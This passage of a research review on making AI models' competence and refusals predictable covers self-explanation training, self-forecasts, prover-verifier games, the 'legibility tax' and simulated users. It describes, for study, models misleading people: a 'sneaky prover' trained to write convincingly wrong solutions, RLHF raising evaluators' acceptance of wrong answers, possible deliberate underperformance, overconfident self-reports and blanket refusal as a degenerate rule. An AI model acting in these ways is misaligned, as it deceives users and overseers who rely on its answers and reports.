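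The researchers used R² to measure how well the stated probabilities agreed with the model's own flips. R² is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for a model that states the average probability for every coin, and negative for a model that does worse than that. For the 40 coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. For the ten coins left out of consistency training, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about the same as for a model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins directly.

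This method could carry over to competence quite easily, though Pres and colleagues did not try it. If "heads" meant a right answer, a coin's probability of heads would be the model's success rate on one kind of task, such as converting currencies. The same score would then reward a model for stating success rates that match its record.

### Rules about refusals

Their second experiment used ten categories of sensitive request, including privacy, stereotypes and dangerous activities. For each category, the model described in a few sentences what it would refuse, what it would write, and under what conditions. No formula can score such a rule, so Pres and colleagues used a jury of eight copies of the model, instructing four to judge by an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and four to reject one. Each juror decided whether the response followed the rule. The researchers expected vague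 rules to divide the jury, since jurors with different values would read them differently.

The researchers needed several such safeguards because empty rules are easy to follow. In early attempts, the model often drifted towards claiming that it would "be safe" in every situation, which is compatible with almost any response. A model that claims to refuse everything, and does, also follows its rule perfectly. The researchers therefore added a reward during behaviour training for engaging with requests that the rule allowed.

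Google's Gemini, acting as an outside auditor, then read each rule and wrote new requests that it predicted the model would refuse. Before training, the model refused 36% of them. After explanation training, it refused 92% and still complied with 99% of the requests Gemini predicted it would accept.

In another test, the auditor predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the rule. Pres and colleagues report the normalised simulatability gain,

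gain = (accuracy with rule − accuracy without rule) / (1 − accuracy without rule),

which is the share of prediction errors that the rule removes. The fourth column below follows from the two before it.

| Training | Accuracy without rule | Gain from rule | Accuracy with rule | Expected refusals that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | −0.09 | about 71% | 36% |
| Explanation | 73.2% | 0.81 | about 95% | 92% |
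| Behaviour | 78.5% | −0.29 | about 72% | 62% |

Explanation training often made a rule accurate by making it narrow. When the researchers asked the trained model how it handles requests about its identity or about human control over AI, it replied that it wouldn't explain how to hack credit card systems or describe suicide methods, which has very little to do with that category. The model then wrote a policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over a company's projects, and the new rule did not forbid this. An auditor working from such a rule would write extreme requests that most models refuse, so part of the rise to 92% may reflect easier test questions. The 400 borderline requests avoid this problem because they were the same for every version of the model. Even with those requests, the auditor may have learned mainly that the model complies with almost everything except extreme requests.

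The method also needs examples from both sides of the boundary. When Pres and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly every training request, a vague rule fitted the responses as well as a precise one did. The resulting rules were little help in predicting refusals.

### Easier to predict without an explanation

Behaviour training raised the auditor's accuracy from 73.0% to 78.5% when the auditor was not given the rule. Without a description of the model, the auditor could draw only on general expectations about how an assistant behaves, and the trained model fitted those better. This is the result in *Self-CTRL* closest to legible motion, since training made the behaviour itself easier for an onlooker to predict.

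The rules don't seem to have caused the rise in the auditor's accuracy. In a comparison run, the model judged which responses it would endorse without seeing any rule, and the researchers rewarded it for those responses. The auditor's accuracy rose even further, to 81.5%. Pres and colleagues suggest that both kinds of training pushed the model towards a generic, well-behaved default. On the behaviour-trained model, the auditor did worse with the rule than without it, because the rules had stayed vague and the model did not always follow them on new requests.

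None of this shows that people can tell which tasks a model will get right. The experiments tested refusals and the biases of imaginary coins, and the auditor was another language model. Refusals are also easier to change than competence. A little training can make a model refuse a kind of request, but a model can't become good at contract law just by claiming to be in its explanation. But it could fail on purpose to match an explanation that understates its ability, so developers who used behaviour training for competence would have to guard against that.

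### Whether explanations help anyone predict a model

Researchers disagree about how much a model's own explanations help others predict it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that they do help. They gave 18 models short profiles from public datasets and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation, for example on whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer on a profile that differed from the original in at most two details.

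The explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models by 4 to 11 percentage points, removing 11% to 37% of their errors. But the researchers classed 5% to 15% of the explanations as highly misleading because all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one example, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

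A model's own explanations helped slightly more than those written by another model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, they removed 35.9% of prediction errors, compared with 31.7% for the other models' explanations. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasoning that another capable model could have supplied. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern with questions about a passage of text. Reasoning that a Llama model wrote before answering improved predictions of its later answers by 24 percentage points and predictions of other models' answers by 18 points. Explanations written after the answer improved predictions by only about 3 to 4 points.

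In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result with stranger behaviour. They collected surprising responses, many of them mistakes, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent find the cause of each by editing the request and trying again. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers a piece of code could produce on 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so on only 1 of 30. Knowing this would help a programmer see where the model fails.

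The researchers trained two Qwen models, one small and one very large, to explain their own behaviour. Other models then read an explanation along with the conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the response. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Those from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The strong predictors already did well from the conversation alone, and the explanations often confidently gave a specific cause that was wrong.

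The two studies may both be right about the material they tested. Karvonen and colleagues point out that classifying tidy profiles differs from explaining odd behaviour in long, messy conversations. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the strongest models available, so their test could have missed harm to stronger ones. The odd cases matter more for legible competence, because people most need help with failures they wouldn't expect.

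Training worked better when Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models only to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their response. On new cases, the two trained models predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversation, though Opus is much stronger than the smaller of the two. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behavior just as well, so the first model showed no sign of having special access to its own workings. This fits the view in the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. An explanation could still be useful without introspection, just as a colleague's description of someone can be.

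In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions, first without its explanations and then with them. The participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Part of the extra confidence may come from seeing each question twice, but the explanations clearly raised confidence far more than accuracy. On average, the explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. One explanation misled a participant by comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, which the participant took to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

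### Forecasts before an attempt

A model could predict whether it will succeed at a task instead of giving an explanation. Of the statements researchers have tested, these predictions come closest to describing the limits of what a model can do, because they are about work it hasn't done yet.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast. (*Beyond Calibration* (2026) deals with the same problem by instructing models not to solve the question.) Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models did not generally forecast better,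 except within the Claude family.

Overconfidence has persisted in more recent tests. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models forecast their success at command-line tasks. On one set, they overestimated their success rate by 13 (GLM-5.2) to 38 (Qwen3.5-9B) percentage points. On a harder set, the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rate fell.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 100 substantial repairs to real software. For each repair, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success once before the work, when it could read the code but not run it, and again after reading the finished repair.

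| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUC before | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Before starting the repairs, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average. With the payoffs used earlier (a = 1, λ = 0.5, β = 1), a user who believed these estimates would hand over every repair and average 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56, compared with 0.50 for working alone. A developer could correct this optimism by lowering all the estimates, but this wouldn't raise the low AUCs. Asking several models wouldn't have helped much either. The three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

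Estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, though not by a statistically significant amount. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished repair can look convincing and distract from how hard the task was. On one task, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a setting. After reading the repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed. When the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating, its estimates became less overconfident, although for GPT they fell by about as much on successful repairs as on failed ones.

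*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found the reverse with agents that act in an environment. All eight models expected almost complete success before they started. They judged the outcome more accurately afterward, but still tended to overestimate it. An agent may more easily tell whether it has met a requirement of that kind than whether a repair works.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The model could decline any job, and half the jobs were within its ability. If it accepts a share r of the jobs it can do and a share w of those it can't, its average profit per job is

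0.5r − 0.5w.

Accepting every job earns nothing on average, while accepting 65% of the first group and 35% of the second earns 15 cents per job. By the fifth job, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptances to about half, and its profits rose even though its forecasts were no better at separating the jobs. It could tell them apart to some extent from the start, but gained little from this while it accepted nearly everything. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Every model still forecast success more than half the time after failing half the jobs it had seen. Barkan and colleagues found that the models chose sensibly given their forecasts, so the forecasts limited their performance.

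Unless a model can state which kinds of task it does well, users have to ask it about every task separately. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were comparatively unreliable predictors of their performance. Their performance also varied widely between tasks that used the same dataset. A model might, for instance, predict people's incomes well from census records but predict their occupations badly from the same records. Even an honest claim to be good with census data would then mislead users, and a more accurate description would have to cover each task separately.

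## What legibility costs in capability

Training a model to be legible can make it worse at its work. A tax assistant trained this way might get more returns wrong, decline more questions, or take longer to answer. Developers have to measure all three effects, because they can often reduce one by increasing another.

### Lower accuracy, fewer tasks and longer answers

Training a model to reason legibly can reduce its accuracy only slightly. DeepSeek's models began mixing languages in their reasoning during reinforcement learning, so the company added a reward for keeping to one language. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this reward left a 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered its programming scores.

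A model that attempts fewer tasks leaves more work to the user. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a program that screened data-tidying tasks for GPT-3 models raised the share of correct answers from 55.2% to 69.2%. Out of every 100 tasks, that means about 54 right answers instead of 55, and 24 wrong ones instead of 45. The user has to handle the other 21 or so tasks another way. The screening also saved computation, since GPT-3 never ran on the rejected tasks.

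Clear working can also take more text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied the reasoning that 12 open models write before they answer. They gave this reasoning, cut off at various points, to two much smaller models and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. OpenReasoning-32B's reasoning was the second most helpful and averaged 5,716 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B's ranked seventh and averaged 686.

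A developer can express lost accuracy as the extra computation a model needs, when people use it, to regain its old performance. Jan Leike suggests measuring the tax this way in his 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If the model always has to make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

### Prover-verifier games

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known measurement of such a loss of capability. The researchers wanted a model whose solutions to school mathematics problems people could check quickly. They call this property legibility, but it is checkability, because it concerns whether an answer is right rather than which tasks the model will manage. In their game, a large model called the prover writes a worked solution, and a much smaller model called the verifier scores how likely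 the solution is to be correct.

They define checkability by two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless, and one that accepted everything would be easy to fool. No real model meets either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed for approximate versions. To find the weak points in the verifier, they trained the prover to play two roles. The "helpful" prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover tries to write wrong ones that it accepts. Both are the same model with different instructions. Training goes in rounds:

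1. The researchers train a verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning against this verifier, assigning it one of the two roles at random each time.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start again, with fresh copies of both models.

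A trick that fools the verifier in one round therefore becomes training material for the next. Early in training, a sneaky solution to a problem about selling lemonade included speculation about the seller's relatives. By the fourth round, the flaws were harder to see. In a problem about painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon, the sneaky prover set out every step neatly but gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which meant buying four gallons instead of three.

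The prover's reward depends on V′, the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for that batch of solutions to the problem:

| Verifier's score | Solution suits the role | Solution does not suit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Above average (V′ > 0) | V′ | −V′ |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore loses 1 for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing, but only 0.5 for a wrong one that scores 0.5 above average. Rewarding persuasiveness over correctness in such cases may have lowered accuracy somewhat. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it produced less robust verifiers. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon looked so different that the verifier could tell them apart by style, without learning to find errors.

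### How well people could check the solutions

For comparison, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a prover trained only to get the right answer. The prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where users most need to check the answer.

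Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end they did as well on them as on the starting model's solutions, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems. The main study collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people. It excluded about a third of the problems in each round because the researchers didn't have both right and wrong solutions for them. Participants saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so they had good reason to stay alert. Someone using a model that is nearly always right might check less carefully.

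The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. People caught fewer of its errors in later rounds, which suggests solutions that fool a small model also tend to fool people. But this comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

The method also depends on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. It worked when the verifier's pretraining used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much compute as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. When the two models were the same size, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for people to check, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes.

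### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by training for checkability a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that in that study the prover trained only on correctness reached about 80% accuracy, while the one trained in the prover-verifier game reached about 60%. OpenAI says the game achieves half the improvement that training for correctness gives. These figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

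By Leike's measure, the tax could be as low as 100%, or one extra attempt per problem. If a model solves 60% of problems on each attempt, its attempts are independent, and the verifier always picks out a correct solution when there is one, two attempts would solve 1 − 0.4² = 84%. The actual tax is probably higher, because a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again and verifiers make mistakes.

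Kirchner and colleagues suspect that their figure overstates the necessary loss. The prover had to work out the answer and present it in the same text, so training it to write clearly also restricted how it could reason. They suggest letting one model reason without that restriction and training another to turn the result into a clear argument.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried this division of labour. They first trained a "solver" only to get the right answer. They then trained a "translator" to rewrite the solver's solution in a form the verifier could check, keeping the final answer unchanged. A sneaky translator argued for wrong answers. They told it the correct answer so that it could avoid that answer without solving the problem.

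| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Older method, with one model doing both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation reduced accuracy very little. This is unsurprising, since the translator only has to copy the answer. Kim and Lee did not test whether people can check the translations, which is the harder question. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

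The 22.3% may also exaggerate the advantage over the older method. The solver could reason before the translator wrote anything, but the single model had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low accuracy. Their models were also small, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier.

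A translator can make a wrong answer look better than it should. Kim and Lee's reward penalises a translation that scores above average when the solver's answer is wrong, but with four attempts per problem, that penalty is always smaller than the flat penalty of 2 for scoring below average. The translator therefore has little incentive to write an explanation that exposes the solver's mistake.

Separating the two jobs also reduces the loss of accuracy but requires more computation. If a translation is as long as the original solution, the system writes twice as much text for each answer. A developer might accept this for a contract that a lawyer has to approve, but not for a chat about what to cook.

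### What a checkable answer reveals

Checking an answer tells the user whether the model did this task correctly. Over time, checking can also help users learn which tasks the model does reliably, because they can only learn this from past answers if they know which ones were right. But if the errors follow no pattern, a user may check 50 solutions and still have no idea whether the next one will be correct. Kirchner and colleagues asked people to judge finished solutions, not to predict which problems the prover would solve.

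A model can fail a check even when its answer is right, because it may have explained the answer badly or the person checking it may have made a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, show mathematically that each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

One of their examples is an organiser checking whether a conference schedule meets 20 requirements. Each check tests a requirement picked at random, so some may be repeated. If only one requirement is broken, each check has a 5% chance of finding it, and the organiser needs 59 checks to be 95% sure of catching the problem. Checking all 20 in order would be quicker. If five requirements are broken, 11 random checks are enough. But if the organiser makes a mistake on 1% of checks and rejects the schedule whenever a check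 fails, a perfect schedule has a 90% chance of passing 11 checks and only a 55% chance of passing 59.

Zhang and colleagues also had one language model question another about difficult science and general-knowledge problems. Answers that didn't change under questioning were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. Passing a check is good evidence that an answer is right only if we know how likely the check is to catch a wrong one.

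Some tasks have no checkable answer. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't justify in words. A model might be completely reliable at this, but a user would have to learn that from its track record.

### When a less accurate model is worth more

Whether legibility is worth the lost capability depends on what the user gains from it. Suppose model A answers 90% of tax questions correctly, but its errors are scattered, so the user can't tell which answers to doubt. Model B is less accurate, but it fails only on questions about foreign income, which the user can recognise immediately. Under the usual payoffs, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and a user who never makes mistakes earns 0.5 by answering without the model.

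The user accepts everything from A and averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With B, the user accepts the answers outside the weak class and does the rest alone. If B's accuracy is b, this averages

b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5 + 0.5b,

which equals 0.8 when b is 0.6. Model B can therefore be 30 percentage points less accurate than A and still be just as useful.

For other payoffs, let q be A's accuracy, β the loss from a mistake and λ the cost of doing a task oneself. Accepting everything from A averages 1 − (1 − q)(1 + β), and using B averages 1 − λ(1 − b). Setting these equal gives the accuracy at which B breaks even:

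b = 1 − (1 − q)(1 + β)/λ.

| A's accuracy (q) | Loss from a mistake (β) | Cost of doing the task (λ) | Average payoff from A | Accuracy B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 60% |
| 90% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 90% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 90% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 96% |
| 99% | 30 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 38% |

B needs less accuracy when mistakes are more harmful, and more when the user finds the work tedious. The formula applies only if A is accurate enough to be worth accepting, meaning q is at least 1 − λ/(1 + β). Below that, the user ignores A, and B is the better choice if it can do any of the work.

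The example flatters B in several ways. Its user never makes mistakes. If the user is right only 80% of the time, the tasks B leaves to them are worth less, and B needs to be 78% accurate to match A. (In the formula, λ becomes λ + (1 − a)(1 + β), where a is the user's accuracy.)

B's errors must also stay inside the recognisable class. If 5% of its answers outside that class were wrong, A would become the better choice once the class covered more than 25% of the questions, instead of 40%. B's correct answers inside the class don't help, because the user answers those questions themselves anyway. So b is the share of questions on which the user can rely on B, which may be lower than B's benchmark accuracy.

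The user also has to be able to recognise the class easily. If checking whether B can handle a question takes effort k every time, the accuracy B needs rises by k/λ. With k = 0.1, a fifth of the effort of doing the task, the required accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

The same calculation works when the user can check an answer perfectly with effort k. In the prover-verifier study, accepting every answer from the 80% prover would average 0.6, while checking every answer from the 60% prover would average 0.8 − k. The less accurate prover is therefore better if checking takes less than two fifths of the effort of solving the problem. The real advantage would be smaller, because this calculation ignores the mistakes people make when they check and assumes that nobody can usefully check the more accurate prover's answers.

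Developers may still choose A. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that a performance tax of even 10% could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because business customers can easily switch to another company's model. A customer comparing accuracy figures would see B's 60% but not the work it saves. Yet customers don't always choose by benchmark scores. Leike reports that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, but people preferred its answers, even those from a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

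### Whether a trade-off is unavoidable

The argument that legibility must reduce accuracy assumes that the developer has already trained the most accurate model it can, and that no equally accurate model is more legible. Without the second assumption, training for legibility still couldn't improve accuracy, but it might leave it unchanged.

Both premises can hold for a simple model. Bansal and colleagues say that training for accuracy alone may hurt the team when a model has a fixed inductive bias, meaning a limit on the kinds of pattern it can learn. A linear classifier, for instance, divides cases with a single straight boundary, so tilting the boundary to get one cluster of cases right may misclassify part of another. This happened with their artificial clusters, where the linear classifier became more useful but less accurate.

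A more flexible model can bend its boundary to fit both clusters. After ordinary training, Bansal and colleagues' neural network classified every case in the same dataset correctly. When they trained it for the team's payoff, its accuracy fell to 90%, even though a classifier that was always right and fully confident would have achieved the highest possible payoff. The training procedure caused the drop, since the network was capable of perfect accuracy.

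Legibility does not logically require giving up capability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a system that always gives the best possible result is also perfectly predictable. Imperfect systems can also be equally accurate but differ greatly in predictability, like the paper's six imaginary driving systems.

Comparisons of existing models give only weak support for a trade-off. Roytburg and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and the most useful reasoning, though that reasoning was long and repetitive. The models also differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show how much accuracy one of them would lose if its training rewarded clearer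 reasoning.

A more modest claim, which is easier to defend, is that legibility takes up part of a fixed training budget that could otherwise go towards accuracy. Suppose a legal assistant can learn 80 of 100 topics within its budget. If the developer trains it on the 80 easiest, the 20 it misses may be scattered across different areas of law. If the developer wants it to master whole areas, it has to learn some harder topics too, and may get through only 70. With a larger budget it could learn all 100, and the conflict would disappear.

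It is still unknown how much capability a language model would lose if trained for legible competence. The 20-point loss in the prover-verifier study came from making solutions checkable, and DeepSeek's slight loss came from making reasoning readable. Neither experiment was designed to shift a language model's errors into a class that people could recognise.

### Whether better models will make legibility unnecessary

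If models soon make almost no mistakes, there may be little point in giving up accuracy to make their mistakes predictable. The break-even formula supports this, as long as the stakes stay the same. With the usual payoffs, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is three times A's error rate, which is 30 percentage points when A is 90% accurate but only 3 points when A is 99% accurate. In the second case, a developer that gave up 20 points of accuracy for legibility would make the user worse off.

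However, Epoch AI's tests showed that models are not yet that reliable on all kinds of work. Even rare errors can add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake, if its errors are independent and it doesn't correct them.

The stakes may also rise, since people who trust a model with a paragraph today may trust it with a company's accounts next year. If A is 99% accurate but a mistake does 30 times as much harm as a right answer does good, B breaks even at 38%. Rising capability lowers the value of legibility only if error rates fall faster than the harm from each error grows.

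People may also become worse at catching the errors that remain. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people monitoring automated systems checked them less as the systems became more reliable. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, but the user goes from catching 80% of the errors to 10%. The share of answers with an unnoticed error falls from 2% to 0.9%. The user is still better off, but unnoticed errors have fallen by only about half, even though total errors have fallen by 90%.

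*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, found a similar effect over a much shorter time. Participants noticed a hidden defect in an agent's work more often when it came straight after an obvious failure. Much of this advantage disappeared if the agent did a task correctly in between. One participant, who had failed a task they thought had gone well, said they checked more thoroughly in the next round.

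The study argues that good oversight shouldn't require constant vigilance, since delegating routine work can be sensible. To delegate safely, users need to know which work is routine for the model. If the model's few remaining errors were all on questions about foreign income, a user could check those answers carefully and leave the rest alone, which is much easier than watching every answer for one mistake in a hundred.

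## What happens when training uses a wrong picture of the user

Every method that trains for legibility needs an observer model, because people can't react to each of the thousands of answers the system writes during training. LACIE used a language model as its listener, and Bansal and colleagues used a formula for a rational user. If the observer model is wrong, the training score can rise while real users form false beliefs about the system.

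### Accurate belief as a target

One argument for the safety of such training is that it rewards accurate beliefs about the model rather than favourable ones. Vafa and colleagues consider a model best when people can most reliably infer where it will succeed, even if they rightly distrust it on half of their questions.

Suppose a model does a kind of task correctly with probability p, and people believe that this probability is b. The legibility error on these tasks averages

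p(1 − p) + (b − p)².

The first part reflects chance and doesn't depend on what people believe. The second part is zero only when b equals p. If a tax assistant gets 40% of questions about foreign pensions right, the error is 0.24 when people expect 40% and 0.49 when they expect 90%. Overselling the assistant would therefore make its score worse.

The argument depends on four assumptions:

- Real users react as the listener in training does.
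- The developer knows which answers were right.
- The developer really does train for accurate belief.
- Training changes what people believe, not what the model gets right.

### Simulated listeners and real users

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested language models as stand-ins for people who decide whether to rely on an AI. They compared the models' choices with those of 50 people in an earlier study. The people saw only the beginning of an answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chose whether to rely on the rest or look the answer up. The table shows how often people and three of the models relied on answers about college mathematics.

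| Wording of the answer | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong certainty | 90% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| Moderate certainty | 59% | 9% | 3% | 95% |
| Weak certainty | 15% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

A developer who used Qwen as the listener would probably end up with a model that sounds far too certain, because Qwen rejected most answers even when they sounded confident. With Phi as the listener, the model would have to sound extremely unsure before Phi rejected a wrong answer.

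Wang and Hu also tried larger models with a different procedure. The best, Mistral Small, was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points across five subjects and three levels of certainty, compared with 27.2 points for predicting the overall human average every time. But it was worse at predicting differences between subjects than a rule that assumed there were none. These were all open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so today's leading models might do better.

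More capable models are not reliably better at imitating users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same customer-service problems to the same AI agent. They scored how closely each simulated user resembled real ones, from 0 to 100. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave all their information at once. When the agent made mistakes, they quietly changed course where people would have objected. Training with users who let mistakes pass gives a model little incentive to warn about them.

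Legibility training depends most on how people revise their beliefs. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, studied this with debate topics such as universal basic income, not beliefs about AI. They had 391 people read three Reddit comments on each topic, then had six models simulate each person. When the models knew a person's starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias. But they changed their opinions more often than people did, and by smaller amounts. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Adding a person's background and personality did not consistently help, and without the real starting opinions the simulations failed altogether. Since one answer rarely changes what people expect of a model on another question, training with a simulated user like this could overestimate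 how much real users learn from each answer.

Training an assistant with an unrealistic simulated user can fail to make it better for real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. The assistant trained with it improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulated user, but real people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance.

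The same study suggests a remedy, which is to fine-tune the simulated user on messages from real chats. When Suh and colleagues did this, people preferred the resulting assistant to the original 58.1% of the time. It also did best with simulated users it had not trained with, including one based on chats from a different period and with different AI models. Developers can therefore test a model with several listeners to check whether it has merely adapted to one listener's quirks. They can also limit how far training moves a model from ordinary behaviour, as Dragan and Srinivasa's trust region did for robots.

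However, the 283 people in Suh and colleagues' study judged which assistant they preferred, not which tasks an assistant could do. A listener fitted to one setting may also fail in another. For example, UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned on chat users' messages in much the same way, scored only 62.0 in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' customer-service comparison.

A model that is accurate about the average user can still be wrong about every individual. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions and explained that it advised selectively. People who considered themselves financial experts accepted more of the advice they did get, while people who rated their expertise low tended to accept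 less. A listener based on the average user might show almost no effect, so a developer would miss both reactions.

Users also change. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that domain experts adjusted their expectations of a question-answering system within a single session, as they learned its limits. A listener fitted to users a year ago may therefore predict mistakes that users have since learned not to make. Developers can use separate listeners for experts and novices and refit them regularly, but each refit requires new data from people.

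### Tasks whose answers nobody knows

To reward accurate user beliefs, a developer must know whether the model's answer was right. When the developer doesn't know, they might use a rater's verdict instead. Let r be 1 if the rater thinks the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let b be the user's degree of belief that it is right. Training then minimises (b − r)². If a wrong answer fully convinces both the rater and the user, b and r are both 1 and the error is zero, so training rewards the model for persuading them both.

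Something similar happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to write answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this training with two small models. One answered questions about long passages, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

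| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

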